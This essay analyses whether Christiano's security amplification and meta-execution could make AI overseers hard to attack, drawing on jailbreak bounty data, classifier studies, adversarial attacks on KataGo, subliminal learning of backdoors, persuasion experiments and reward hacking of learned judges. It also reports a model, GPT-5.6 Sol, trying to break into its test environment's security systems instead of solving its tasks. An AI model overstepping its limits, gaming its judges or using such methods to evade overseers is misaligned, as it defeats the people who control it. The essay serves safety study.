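Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal. He still found the basic approach plausible but wrote that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". The note gives no reason. The discussion in *Prize for probable problems* offers two possible explanations, though connecting either to the note is an inference.

In the post, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. He listed several possible obstacles, including that some important parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person but impossible to split up safely. He said security amplification might be impossible for a related reason.

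A commenter called eric_langlois won $3,000 for an objection to meta-execution. It starts from the observation that meta-execution appears to be Turing complete, meaning that with suitable workers and enough resources, it can carry out any computation a computer can. Workers could simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes them one at a time. They could keep the tape behind one pointer and the head's position behind another, and each worker would perform one harmless step, such as reading a symbol or looking up a rule. An attacker might therefore be able to write an input that works as a program, which the group runs without any worker seeing anything dangerous.

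Langlois acknowledged that a particular group of workers might not behave like this, even though the framework allows it. But he suspected that any group useful for answering general questions would, since computer systems are often accidentally Turing complete. He compared the danger to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker takes over a computer by stringing together fragments of legitimate code already on it. The danger also resembles prompt injection, because in both cases the system should only examine the material but treats it as instructions.

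William Saunders argued that if the group can run arbitrary programs, its safety depends on harmful inputs being hard to find or rarely succeeding. Workers who see only small pieces of an input may be worse at noticing that it is harmful than someone who could read all of it, so the restriction that protects each worker could make the whole group easier to attack.

The objection shows that safe workers don't guarantee a safe group, but it doesn't show that the group would be easy to attack, since the attacker must still get the workers to run the program. When he announced the prize, Christiano said only that the objection made it intuitive that security amplification is probably harder than it looks.

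Christiano had made a similar point himself in *Universality and Security Amplification*, where he considered how cooperative workers could form an uncooperative group with no attacker present. For example, one worker might ask what the user wants and receive a description of the user's values, and another might then ask which action is best according to those values. Both questions are reasonable, but the group may now be pursuing a fixed description of the user's wishes rather than helping the user to correct it. Christiano thought that good sense alone wouldn't prevent this, and that the workers would need to understand which kinds of optimization cause it.

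The other possible explanation is a remark Christiano made to another participant in the prize discussion. He said that this person's earlier comment had ruled out some lines of argument about security amplification and "forced me to lower my overall goals", but he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form. This would fit *Universality and Security Amplification*, which concedes that amplification must give up some human abilities, such as good translation. Without them, the system needs some other safe way to draw on human expertise.

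Discussion of the idea later faded. In a comment under the 2016 proposal, a reader asked why people rarely mentioned security amplification or meta-execution any more. A search of LessWrong, a forum that had hosted much of the debate, had found one passing reference to either term in three years. The reader wondered whether people no longer considered the problem important, had found it too hard, or had too many other approaches to work on. In the only other comment on the proposal, someone wrote that the approach sounded to them like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

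## What jailbreak results measure, and why they may say little about amplification

Christiano measured security by how hard it is to find an input that makes a policy fail. Many published jailbreak results instead report how often attacks chosen in advance succeed. Training a model on every attack in a test set can bring that rate close to zero, yet a new attack may be as easy to find as before.

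OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety statement about the company's model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. Attacks therefore succeeded 8.5% of the time instead of 41%. An attacker limited to picking attacks at random from that set would need about twelve tries on average to succeed, up from about two and a half, which is hardly any protection. An attacker who has to invent a new attack might need far longer, and the success rate doesn't show how long.

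In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report a success rate and also try to measure how much effort an attack takes. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their classifiers are separate models trained to monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block harmful material. On a fixed set of jailbreak attempts held out from training, a model refused over 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them.

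To measure how hard it was to jailbreak a model guarded by classifiers, researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on the great majority of harmful requests in a domain. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got full detail on more than six. One report seemed to succeed, but a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. An attacker needs only the most easily exploited weakness in the whole system, which may lie outside the models.

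The early version also refused far more often than later ones. A system that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so how hard a system is to jailbreak means little unless we also know how often it refuses.

### The cost of finding a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures the effort of an attack in hours of expert work. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took over 7 hours and required a new attack. Other areas had weaker protection. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's testing, Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10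 minutes for other harmful content.

A forty-fold rise in six months resembles the multiplicative growth Christiano wanted, but developers achieved it by a different method. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the rise to additional safety training, real-time monitoring, and work to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Christiano wanted a method that also protects against weaknesses no defender has found.

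More capable models weren't much more secure either. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Christiano expected a single mechanism to amplify both capability and security. A comparison between different companies' models doesn't test that, but it suggests that making an overseer more capable won't automatically make it harder to attack.

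*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on the effort needed to attack guarded models, based on tests of four successive Anthropic systems. Red-teamers, who are paid to test a system by attacking it, tried to get answers to eight weapons-related questions. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

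| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts per high-risk jailbreak | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | None |
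| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | None |

The production system first checks the guarded model's internal activity with a detector that uses very little computation, then passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and added 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours.

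These are good results, but too few jailbreaks succeeded to rank the systems with confidence. If the production system and the last generation were equally easy to break, the production system would still have one or none of the two systems' fourteen high-risk jailbreaks about 15% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and bounty rules changed between tests. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

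In July 2026, the safety nonprofit FAR.AI priced jailbreak attacks in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on four leading models. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

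Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of $58 and $278 each. The experts' combinations included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, and were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok and about 26 times as likely to work on Gemini. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, an attacker using this method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

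That lower bound applies only to attackers who search the same way. Timm and colleagues left out methods that try an attack, observe the response and adjust. Their searches also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute developed one in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, so the two teams may not have faced the same defences, but the results still show how much the effort needed for a jailbreak depends on the attacker.

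Automation further reduces the effort needed to find jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Defenders also automate their searches, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a safety document for that family of models, reports over 700,000 hours of GPU time spent looking for universal jailbreaks.

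Most measurements of the effort needed for a jailbreak probably overestimate the effort needed to fool an overseer. A universal jailbreak has to produce detailed, correct answers to many different requests, whereas someone attacking an overseer may need only one wrong approval. Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. This loss hinders an attacker who wants expert help from the model much more than one who only wants a bad plan approved.

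### Longer thinking

Security amplification aims to make attacks harder by spending more computation on each decision. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya, Barak and colleagues, January 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of a simpler version of this idea, in which a single model gets more time to reason before it answers. The tests used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In many tests, though not all, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as reasoning time grew, without any training against those attacks.

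This result is more encouraging for amplification than a refusal rate, because the weights stayed the same and only the amount of work changed. But the study measured how often given attacks succeeded, and a falling success rate doesn't show how much longer an attacker would need to find one that works. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) later disputed how general the benefit is, finding that more reasoning makes models less robust when attackers can see the intermediate steps. An amplified group produces a lot of intermediate text, so it would matter who can read it.

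### Whom the model fails

The attacks Christiano describes turn an agent against the person it serves, whereas a jailbroken model usually breaks its developer's rules to do what its user asks.

In Anthropic's bounty programme, participants asked the model for information about weapons and sometimes got it. When it answered, the model was helping the participant. Such an exchange was an attack in Christiano's sense if the model serves Anthropic, but not if it serves the participant.

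The service chatbot described earlier, which sometimes leaked a password to a hostile customer, is easier to classify. It worked for the business that had deployed it, so it failed the business when it obeyed the customer. The customer's message may look just like a jailbreak, but it counts as an attack because the chatbot wasn't working for the customer.

The third case involves no hostile message. OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation, along with the opportunity to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, tried to break in during 56% of tests in which it had been told to develop exploits. Astra never did. A hard problem was enough to make Sol fail whoever had set the task, so by Christiano's measure, an input that produces this failure takes almost no effort to find. OpenAI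 designed the tests to elicit this behavior, so the 56% doesn't describe ordinary use. Even so, this failure is more worrying for amplification than a jailbreak, because the workers in an amplified group would often face hard problems.

Jailbreaks may be easier than attacks that turn a model against its user, because developers train language models to help their users and then add exceptions for harmful requests. A jailbreak only has to defeat an exception, and the model then helps as it usually does. An attacker who wants to turn the model against its user has to overcome its general tendency to help.

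Prompt injection is closer to Christiano's attack than a jailbreak is, because it turns a model against its own user. The same is true when a learned judge approves a bad answer because of its wording, since this fails the developer who relies on the judge's scores. Both failures occur in practice, so a model's habit of helping its user is weaker protection than it might seem. Perhaps this is because the model has to work out which text expresses its user's wishes, and an attacker can imitate that text.

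Jailbreak figures could stand in for the more relevant prompt injection figures if models that resist jailbreaks also resisted prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the two as separate findings and reports that Astra is significantly more robust than Sol on both. The two improvements may have a common cause, or OpenAI may have trained against each kind of attack. The UK AI Security Institute found that protection against one kind of harmful request often didn't carry over to others, which is a reason for caution about inferring resistance to prompt injection from jailbreak results.

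Jailbreaks of guarded models also include an attack of Christiano's kind. The classifier is an overseer, because it judges another system's behaviour on the developer's behalf. When a harmful answer gets past it, the classifier has failed the developer, even though the guarded model has obeyed its user. Cunningham and colleagues note that the security of such a system depends mainly on the classifier. The figures in the table therefore partly measure how hard it is to fool an overseer, although this overseer is a language model that reads long texts directly.

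### The argument for weak bearing

Christiano wrote his essays of 2016 to 2018 before chatbot jailbreaks were common, and he doesn't discuss jailbreaks in them. The following argument is reconstructed from those essays and has no single author.

1. **The target is different.** Jailbreaks defeat language models, whereas Christiano's overseer derives from a careful person.
2. **The inputs are different.** Someone writing a jailbreak can usually send thousands of words in almost any form, far more than any worker in his scheme would see.
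3. **The work is organised differently.** A jailbroken model reads the attacker's text as a whole, whereas an amplified group splits it up.
4. **The failure is different.** A jailbroken model usually still obeys its user.

If all four hold, people would find jailbreaks about equally often whether or not security amplification works, so finding them should barely change anyone's opinion of it. Bayes' rule expresses this as follows. Let S be the claim that an amplified overseer can be made secure, and J the observation that people easily jailbreak language models. Then

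odds of S after seeing J = odds of S before × P(J if S is true) / P(J if S is false).

Suppose someone gives S a probability of 30%. If J is 95% likely when S is true and 97% likely when S is false, learning J lowers the probability of S only to 29.6%. But suppose any real overseer will be a language model with a language model's weaknesses. S would then require that people can make language models secure, which would make J less likely. If J is 50% likely when S is true and 95% likely when S is false, learning J lowers the probability of S to about 18%. These numbers are illustrative, but the difference between the two results shows that the dispute is about how closely a real overseer would resemble the models that people jailbreak.

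Anyone who dismisses jailbreaks for these four reasons also can't count improvements in jailbreak resistance, such as the forty-fold rise in attack time or the falling discovery rates for Anthropic's classifiers, as support for amplification.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise shows that people and language models differ, but not that people are harder to attack. No one has run a bounty programme in which 405 red-teamers try to turn a careful, well-briefed person against their own side by text alone, so Christiano's belief that others can't reliably exploit such a person is still a judgement. The nearest measurements in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* come from large studies of persuasion, in which the UK AI Security Institute recorded people's views on political issues before and after conversations with AI models. Larger models shifted opinions further, and training a model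 specifically to persuade increased the effect. Shifting a member of the public's view on a political issue is far easier than getting an expert to sabotage a project. But crafted text is becoming more persuasive, and Christiano's overseer would face systems that are better at writing it than people are.

There is also a practical objection to the first premise, which is true of Christiano's proposal but wouldn't apply to an amplified overseer built the way Anthropic builds its classifiers. Anthropic trains them from language models, using examples that other language models wrote to fit a set of rules, rather than starting from a careful person's step-by-step judgements. A developer who did the same would be starting from a policy that people already know how to attack.

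The second premise is the easiest to confirm. In one analysis, Cunningham and colleagues cut jailbreak conversations off at 20,000 tokens, roughly 15,000 words, whereas a worker in meta-execution reads a sentence and a few labels. An attacker can therefore send the worker far less, although whether very small inputs are safe is a separate question. The premise fails for any high-bandwidth overseer that reads whole documents, as today's classifiers do.

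Anthropic's work contains a small warning about the third premise. The previous-generation system used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, and the output classifier never saw the input. Attackers could exploit this because some harmful answers look harmless to a reader who doesn't know the question. When one classifier read the whole exchange, the rate of high-risk jailbreaks fell by about half. The evidence is thin, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The result fits Saunders's concern about workers who see only fragments of an input. But workers in meta-execution can ask each other questions, which these two classifiers couldn't do, so the warning is about splitting the input without such communication.

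The same work gives some support for combining overseers. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues paired a text classifier with a detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity, and fewer attacks got past the pair than past either one alone. The pair also beat two text classifiers of different sizes, which scored the exchanges more similarly and so added less to each other. An amplified group made of copies of one policy would lack the first pair's advantage unless its members saw different things. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody was trying to defeat the combination.

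The fourth premise holds for most jailbreaks of an unguarded chatbot, but not for attacks on the classifiers that guard chatbots, on judges, or on assistants that read untrusted material. Anyone who relies on it to dismiss jailbreaks should therefore give more weight to evidence from those systems, whose failures are the kind Christiano described.

The first and third premises also describe the group before distillation. If the distilled network works alone and reads whole inputs, it shares both traits with the models people jailbreak, however carefully the group that trained it split up its work.

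## Whether distillation passes on weaknesses or adds its own

Suppose a person judges plans well but is too quick to approve anything that looks like an emergency. A model that learns to imitate this person will probably inherit the habit, and an attacker who could fool the person can then fool the model. The model may also approve any plan that contains a certain odd string of characters, although the string would make no difference to the person. Nothing in the person's judgements taught the model to do this, so training must have introduced the weakness. We can tell the two kinds of weakness apart by showing the person the same input and seeing whether they fail too.

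The argument that jailbreaks are weak evidence about amplification starts from the premise that Christiano's overseer derives from a careful human. This is a reason to expect the overseer to inherit few weaknesses, but training could still introduce new ones.

Christiano claimed only that his 2016 proposal would remove inherited weaknesses. He treated the weaknesses that distillation adds as a separate problem, along with the possibility that the network can't represent or learn a secure policy. At best, then, his method produces a model as secure as the learning algorithm allows.

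### The learned overseer in the 2018 experiments

In the first experiments, a trained network replaced even the human part of the overseer. Christiano and colleagues recorded how the expert, H, worked with copies of the model, X, and trained a second network, H′, to predict what H would ask next and what H would conclude. They then trained X on the answers that H′ produced with copies of X.

X therefore never learned directly from H, which in these experiments was a hand-written program. H′, the model that predicted H's decisions, needed between 6,000 and 24,000 recorded decisions, depending on the task. It also needed constant updating, because X's answers changed as X improved and H′ had to predict H's responses to the new ones.

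H′ was meant to save human labour, and a project with enough money could consult real people more often. But Christiano and colleagues expected that modelling H on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model, so by 2018 the plan already allowed for an overseer that was a language model imitating a person. Such an overseer derives from a human in that a human supplied its training data, but an attacker would still be dealing with a neural network.

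H′ had one advantage over a chatbot because it saw only short sequences of questions and answers, never the whole problem. X was probably the larger risk, since it read everything and could receive questions unlike any it had trained on. The 2018 paper says that the training questions must cover every subquestion that might come up, and that the designer is responsible for choosing them well. An attacker can look for questions the designer left out.

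### A simple model of the two kinds of weakness

This model simplifies the argument and does not come from a published source. Let D be the hours an attacker needs to find a bad input for the starting model. Amplification multiplies this by m, so the weaknesses that remain in the group take mD hours to find. Distillation then produces a new model, which inherits those weaknesses and has others that training introduced. Let L be the hours needed to find one of these new weaknesses. The attacker will look for whichever kind is easier to find, so an attack on the new model takes the smaller of mD and L hours.

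With D = 10, m = 3 and L = 50, three rounds give these results:

| Round | Hours to attack the amplified group | Hours to attack the distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 |
| 3 | 150 | 50 |

Further rounds leave the distilled model at 50 hours and a group of its copies at 150. Anyone who needs the extra security could use the slow group instead of the fast model, but would gain the factor of three only once. Even that gain depends on amplification working against the weaknesses that distillation adds as well as those it passes on.

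A better amplification method wouldn't help the distilled model for long. If m were 10, the model would reach 50 hours after one round and then stop improving. A better starting point wouldn't help either. If the process began with a person who could resist any attacker for at least 10,000 hours, the first model trained to imitate that person would still resist for only 50. But raising L to 500 would let successive models reach 30, 90, 270 and 500 hours.

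Jailbreaks are evidence about L because they show how secure a network current training methods can produce. They are also evidence about D if the process starts from a language model. They don't measure m, which compares a group with one of its own members, so they don't rule out that amplification can make attacks harder. They are better evidence that the final distilled model would probably be easy to attack.

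Jailbreaks are ambiguous even as evidence about L, because a language model learns from text by millions of people and may get some of its credulity from them. If a jailbreak would also mislead many of those people, the model may have inherited the weakness, and amplification could in principle remove it. A jailbreak that would mislead nobody is stronger evidence that training introduced the weakness. The attack times from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute don't distinguish inherited weaknesses from introduced ones. They also reflect today's methods, and L should rise as training improves.

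The model may understate how much security distillation loses, because it assumes no loss below the cap. Suppose instead that each new model keeps only a fraction f of the group's security. Security then grows only if f × m is greater than one. With m = 3 and f = 0.3, each round multiplies the attack time by 0.9, so after three rounds it falls from 10 hours to about 7.

### Yudkowsky's objection

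In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) asked how quickly safety disappears as imitation becomes less exact. He thought an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid many of the usual dangers of machine learning, because its outputs would have only the properties of the person's outputs. But he expected exact imitation to be harder than outperforming the person. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats a historical master than one whose games a scholar would mistake for the master's.

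Real imitations will therefore be inexact, and Yudkowsky thought the danger depends on how they differ from the original. He thought a copy slightly less intelligent than the good person it imitates would still be fairly safe. A copy that merely passes for the person in conversation might have any harmful property that people can't detect. He expected a clever attacker to quickly defeat a copy whose outputs are only numerically close to the person's.

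Ordinary testing is slow to find a hidden difference. Yudkowsky imagined an imitator that puts one millionth of its probability on messages chosen by an adversary and otherwise predicts the person perfectly. Each sample of the person's real behaviour lowers the odds on the imitator by only about one part in a million, so it takes roughly seven million samples to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. In his example, each sample was a person thinking for a day. Christiano replied that a cleverer method could probably rule out each bad imitator with a small, fixed number of samples.

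In a later discussion, Yudkowsky said that gradient descent leaves "weird squiggles" in what networks learn. A network responds as intended to most inputs, but very differently to some that look typical and were never in its training data. The standard demonstration is adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. He didn't think that any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles.

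Christiano agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation, but said he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant by squiggles. If a system keeps running into unusual inputs, its developers can train it on those inputs and repeat until it handles them. His best guess about adversarial examples was that a network needs more capacity and data to get every altered image right than to get most of them right. He thought training on adversarial examples would probably work with enough of both.

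He saw the harder problem as a rare failure so severe that nobody could correct it afterwards, for example if a model disabled the process meant to fix it. A model can avoid such failures without being an exact copy of anyone, and it can make plenty of ordinary mistakes as long as it keeps well away from irreversible harm.

To train for this, Christiano wanted the amplified group to search for inputs on which the new model behaves badly. The group could be fallible. A 10% failure rate would mean that 10% of its searches fail, which is different from the new model misbehaving on 10% of inputs. Another participant objected that the group might perform well on average and still fail on the one model that mattered. Christiano answered that the group would repeat the search on the current model throughout training, so persistent failure on that model would count as poor average performance.

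The search has to be much more likely to find a bad input during training than an attacker is afterwards. Christiano suggested that the group could gain this advantage by looking inside the network, setting its internal activity directly instead of finding an input that produces it, or settling for anything that looked remotely suspicious. He accepted that if no such search is possible, the approach fails.

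So far, the evidence favours Yudkowsky on whether odd inputs will keep causing failures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that after almost a decade of research, an image classifier with one of the best defences labelled 74% of ordinary images correctly but only 43% of slightly altered ones. Developers have trained language models against jailbreaks for years, but by the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. But these results don't test Christiano's main hope of a model that avoids catastrophic failures, because mislabelling an image or answering a question that should be refused is a much smaller failure.

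### A weakness with no human source

The Go program KataGo gives a clear example of a weakness introduced in training. It learned by playing against itself, so it can't have inherited its weaknesses from a human teacher. Researchers at FAR.AI used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo to train an opponent that beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games.

The attacks on KataGo also provide some rare evidence about m. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo amplifies its network by searching before each move. An early attack won 99% of games against KataGo playing without search, but lost when KataGo searched just 32 positions per move. A later attack won 76% of games against KataGo searching 10 million positions per move, although 2,048 are enough to make it strongly superhuman.

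The contrast suggests that m varies between attacks, although win rates don't measure attack times. A little amplification stopped one attack completely, while a vast amount left the other mostly successful. Christiano called a weakness of the second kind an obstruction. FAR.AI notes that other amplification methods might be more sophisticated than KataGo's search, but they would also have to work in much more complicated settings than Go.

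### Why FAR.AI rated imitative amplification as less exposed

FAR.AI's medium risk rating for imitative amplification combines a high rating for the main system's ability to exploit its helper models with a low rating for its incentive to do so. The main system is the one developers are training. For systems that learn by maximising a helper's score, FAR.AI rates the ability as medium and the incentive as high.

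The incentive is low partly because the model relies on copies of itself. A bad answer from a copy spoils the model's work, so the model has a reason to avoid questions likely to make the copies fail. Christiano's cautious workers were supposed to protect each other in the same way.

This caution works best against weaknesses that the model can identify or predict. A new network may have introduced weaknesses that neither it nor anyone else has detected. FAR.AI's ratings also concern the main system's incentives, and an outside attacker will want to exploit the overseer however it was trained. The rating is therefore a good reason to prefer imitation to reward-based training, but it gives little reason to expect the resulting model to resist attack.

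In 2023, FAR.AI also estimated, in what it called subjective figures, a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem of attacks on AI systems before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that they never will. It deliberately set a low standard for a solution, close to Christiano's, requiring only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

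### What students learn from their teachers

Recent experiments with language models show both kinds of weakness. The most surprising result on inheritance is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Researchers give a teacher model some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
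2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. A student model trains on the teacher's responses.
4. Researchers ask the student about subjects related to the trait, such as its favourite animal.

The student often comes to prefer cats, even though it was trained only on numbers. In the experiments in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the researchers also filtered out any visible reference to the trait before training the student on 10,000 examples. The student doesn't always acquire exactly the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student may become more likely to express a related one.

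A fondness for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed to students in the same way. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, much like the magic phrase in Christiano's example. If one copy of X had a backdoor, perhaps the next X could acquire it from answers that all looked correct, so checking the training data for bad answers wouldn't prevent this.

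Iterated amplification may be unusually prone to subliminal learning, because the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. In the 2018 experiments, X learned from a group made up mostly of its own copies. But H′ wrote the group's final answers, which might weaken any hidden signal. No experiment has tested subliminal learning in an amplified group.

The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, a project that retrained the whole network in each round might avoid the problem. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so LoRA may or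 may not have been involved.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) provides more direct evidence that models come to share weaknesses. It found that distillation made jailbreaks for one model more likely to work on another in all three teacher-student pairs tested.

If distillation only copied the teacher, a student that learned from a safer teacher should become safer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They collected o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, trained three smaller models on those responses, and then tested each model on 3,150 different prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that produced an unsafe answer.

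| Model | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | not applicable |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |

None of the students moved towards the teacher's 3.1%. Llama's small rise could easily be due to chance, but the rises for Gemma and Qwen appeared again when the researchers repeated the training. All three students also got worse at school mathematics problems.

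Zhang and colleagues suggest three causes. About a third of the teacher's responses were careful discussions of sensitive subjects rather than plain refusals, and the students may have learned to discuss these subjects but not to do so carefully. Removing those responses reduced the damage and sometimes reversed it. The students may also have magnified the teacher's few remaining weaknesses. But Zhang and colleagues think the main cause was forgetting, in which training on a narrow new task erases what a network learned earlier.

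A network trained from scratch would have no earlier safety training to forget. In iterated amplification, however, X keeps training as its teacher changes, so forgetting could undo the gains of previous rounds. The experiment doesn't show how large this effect would be. It used LoRA to train small students, updating only about 0.5% as many parameters as each model contains. It also measured success rates on fixed prompts rather than the time needed to find new ones.

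*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation can erode a student's safety training in several families of models, even when the training data is harmless. Examples formatted as chats made the student worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, while examples without that format largely preserved the ability. A person who checked every answer for quality would have no reason to suspect the format.

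Distillation doesn't always make security worse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) examined models distilled from a teacher trained to reason step by step. In one test, hostile prompts made the distilled models leak private data in 49.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary versions, although the distilled models also refused more often. The same models showed more stereotyping. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which robust teachers passed some of their robustness on to students.

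On this evidence, distillation can make a student more or less secure than it was before, and a secure teacher does not guarantee a secure student. Researchers would have to measure f × m in each round to know whether it stays above one.

### Whether a person is a secure starting point

Yudkowsky doubted that people are as hard to manipulate as Christiano believed. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he considered a system of people with below-average intelligence who each think for a single day. He expected that something much more intelligent, trained to win their approval, would manipulate them because they "are not secure systems". As an example of people being manipulated, FAR.AI cites cult members who have lost their possessions, their liberty and sometimes their lives.

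The best recent measurements come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI model, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

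The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had time to prepare. They shifted opinions by an average of 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who initially disagreed with the statement, 48% agreed after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

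Christiano had human attackers in mind when he judged that others couldn't reliably exploit a careful person. A more persuasive AI system might succeed.

The number of checkable claims an AI model made in a conversation was a better predictor of how much it persuaded people than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that the other party had lied was almost unrelated to how many claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who becomes more confident as the number of claims grows, whether or not they are true, would be a poor judge of a long argument from an AI system.

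When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI models to human message length and speed, the models lost their advantage over the best human group. Restricting what an overseer reads may therefore help, but the restricted models were still as persuasive as elite debaters who had practised against AI.

The participants were very different from Christiano's careful overseer. They were online volunteers with no briefing about manipulation and no colleagues to consult, and they were only persuaded to disagree less with a policy. Among those the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is less reassuring for oversight, because the persuasion may need to last only until the overseer approves a plan. The study makes it harder to assume that people are secure against AI persuaders, but it doesn't show how hard it would be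 to win over a well-prepared expert.

Even if such an expert is secure, a faithful copy may be easier to attack. FAR.AI suggests that people may have their own adversarial examples, which nobody has found because experiments on people are expensive. A person also remembers earlier attempts and becomes suspicious. Someone with access to a model of that person could try a million messages, reset the model after each one, and keep any that worked. The attacker could then send one of these to the real overseer, who would be seeing it for the first time.

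## How learned judges hold up when something is optimised against them

Reinforcement learning gives a model much the same advantage that an attacker gets from testing messages on a copy of the overseer. The model writes many answers, and training reinforces those that a judge scores highly. If the judge is frozen, meaning that nobody updates it during training, it can't learn to reject a trick that it has repeatedly accepted.

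Experiments like these are closer to Christiano's question than jailbreaks are, because a learned judge does an overseer's job and, like an overseer, is under pressure from the system being trained. Researchers can also use problems with known answers to measure how far the judge's approval departs from correctness. They call it reward hacking when approval rises because a model is exploiting the judge's errors.

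The results mainly concern distillation by reinforcement learning, since a model that only imitates its overseer has little reason to exploit it.

In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and found significant vulnerabilities in systems that rely on language models as judges, along with some promising ways to make them more robust.

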